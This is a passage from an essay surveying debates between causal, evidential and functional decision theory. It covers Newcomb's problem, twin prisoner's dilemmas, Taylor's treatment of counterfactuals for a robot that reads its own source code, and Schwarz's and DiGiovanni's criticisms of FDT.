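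However, it is odd that so much depends on determinism. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem weights the two assessments by her credence that facts outside her influence determine her act, and the predictor is 99% accurate in either case. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if such facts determine her act and worse by $1,000 if they don't, so she should take one box if she gives determinism a probability of more than about 0.1%. But if she is certain that a random fault could change her choice once in a billion runs, then nothing outside her influence fully determines her act. On the rule as stated, she then defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy that almost always matches her, although so small a chance of a fault would barely change EDT's assessment.

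Kment also represents beliefs as probabilities over possible worlds, as most decision theorists do. This works if the agent knows only that she and her twin share some code. If she knows exactly what the code is, the code returns the same output in every possible world, so there are no worlds in which to evaluate the other act.

### What if the code had been different?

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor (2020) considers an agent in that position. A robot reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. Yet the robot had thought it could take action Y. A world in which A returns Y is incoherent, so Taylor looks for another way to understand what the robot thought.

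The first approach is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While the robot deliberates, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use conditionals such as "If I take Y, I get $10". This is the method of provable implication again, and the robot's reasoning may still lead it to take $5. Taylor also objects that once an observer with more computing power knows that the robot takes X, every conditional that begins "If it takes Y" is trivially true for that observer. The observer therefore can't use these conditionals to judge whether the robot chose well.

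Taylor came to prefer a second view, on which the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken Y, the programmers would have written different code, say B, and the robot would have read B instead of A. This hypothetical world contains no contradiction. A predictor who had studied the code would have studied B and made a different prediction. The self-fulfilling proofs also no longer give the robot a reason to avoid Y, because a proof that A returns X shows only that a robot that takes Y isn't running A, not that taking Y leads to disaster. Schwarz similarly asks why FDT agents don't suppose that they are the *kind* of agent who takes both boxes, since that could have been true.

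Taylor accepts that it is often unclear which code should replace A. One suggestion is a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. If we look instead for the most likely world in which the robot has different code, that world may differ from ours in other ways. A commenter imagines a robot that has repeatedly found that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. The most likely world in which a robot with this experience turns right might be one where right pays $100, so the real robot would turn right expecting $100 and get only $5. Taylor replies that the alternative is even stranger, because it requires a program that really does maximise money to turn right when left pays more.

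It is also unclear how far the change in code should spread. If one team wrote A and installed it in two robots, then both robots would have run B if the team had written B instead. But if two teams on different planets independently wrote A, we have no reason to think the second team would have written something different if the first had written B. Yet these two robots, both running A, would match as reliably as the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune.

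### Does CDT need rescuing?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that people who take one box usually end up richer, but replies that this is because they get better opportunities. When two people are in the same position, each looking at a full transparent box, the one who follows CDT gets more.

He adds that an engineer who wanted successful agents could change what they care about instead of giving them FDT. In his version of the twin dilemma, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. If a prisoner cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, staying silent reduces the total from ten years to two if the clone is silent, and makes no difference if the clone confesses. Similarly, a proud CDT agent who would rather face ruin than give in is a poor target for blackmail. Changing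 what agents care about would solve the engineer's problem, but it doesn't address Carlsmith's case, because he stipulates that the twins are selfish.

FDT's defenders deny that the two agents are in the same position. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) presents Soares's view that FDT agents do well because they are algorithms for which worse outcomes would be contradictory. If a predictor is perfect, nobody can see a full box and take both, so a one-boxer who leaves the $1,000 isn't giving up an outcome she could have had. If the predictor is excellent but imperfect, this can happen, but rarely. Schwarz grants the statistics, but thinks we should compare how theories do across a range of problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

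The defenders have a better answer in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, Schwarz can say that the predictor rewards irrational people, but nobody rewards either twin. A cooperator's partner cooperates only because the partner reasons the same way she does. That makes it harder to call the partner's cooperation good luck and leave it out of her assessment of the choice.

Schwarz describes a case where this sort of reasoning seems to go wrong. A woman is deciding whether to have a child, and having one would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having the child, although she already exists and would be happier without one. One reader answers that no FDT agent could face this problem if every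 generation of her family were certain to choose alike, and that if they were merely likely to, following FDT would make her more likely to exist. Even if that is true, it doesn't help her, because she already exists, just as someone who can see a bomb isn't helped by hearing that people like her rarely meet one.

Counting winnings doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which situations we count. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, since it punishes people for their theory, not their choices. Schwarz replies that there is no neutral test of fairness on which FDT always does best, and that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair too. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue more generally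 that "winning" gives very little guidance until we make some further assumption about what it means.

Some writers think the two sides are answering different questions. The first question in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long exchange with a defender of FDT, is whether the rational act can differ from what the best type of agent to be would do. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes calling FDT a theory of commitment, so that it no longer competes with CDT and EDT. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* keeps the name but drops logical counterfactuals, and explains FDT's odd-looking choices as moves in a game against the predictor.

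This works well for blackmail, where someone can decide in advance never to pay, but less well for Carlsmith's twins, who may have had no chance to commit to anything before they woke up in their rooms. *operationalizing fdt* argues that it wouldn't be sensible for them to defect just because they hadn't committed earlier.

### Right answers and right reasons

That post argues that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason". It then objects to physical CDT by listing cases where CDT seems to give the wrong answer, including the twins and the three copies with buttons. A commenter sees a tension here, arguing that if reasons are what matter, we should ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences instead of checking whether a theory's recommendations match our intuitions.

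DiGiovanni develops this criticism in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He objects to intuitions about which act is correct in a particular case, not to intuitions in general, because these case-specific intuitions seem to depend on other intuitions for their justification. Someone who feels sure that she should cooperate with her twin presumably has a reason, such as the thought that her choice settles what her twin does, or that it is good evidence of what her twin does. The first thought favours FDT and the second favours EDT, and we can't tell from the verdict alone which of them she should trust.

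The woman with the proof should burn the $10 if she cares about what her choice is evidence for, and keep it if she cares about what depends on her choice. We can't decide between EDT and FDT here by appealing to an obviously correct answer, because people who disagree about which kind of reason matters will also disagree about whether she should burn the money. The post's author says he is very uncertain which kind of reason is behind his own intuitions.
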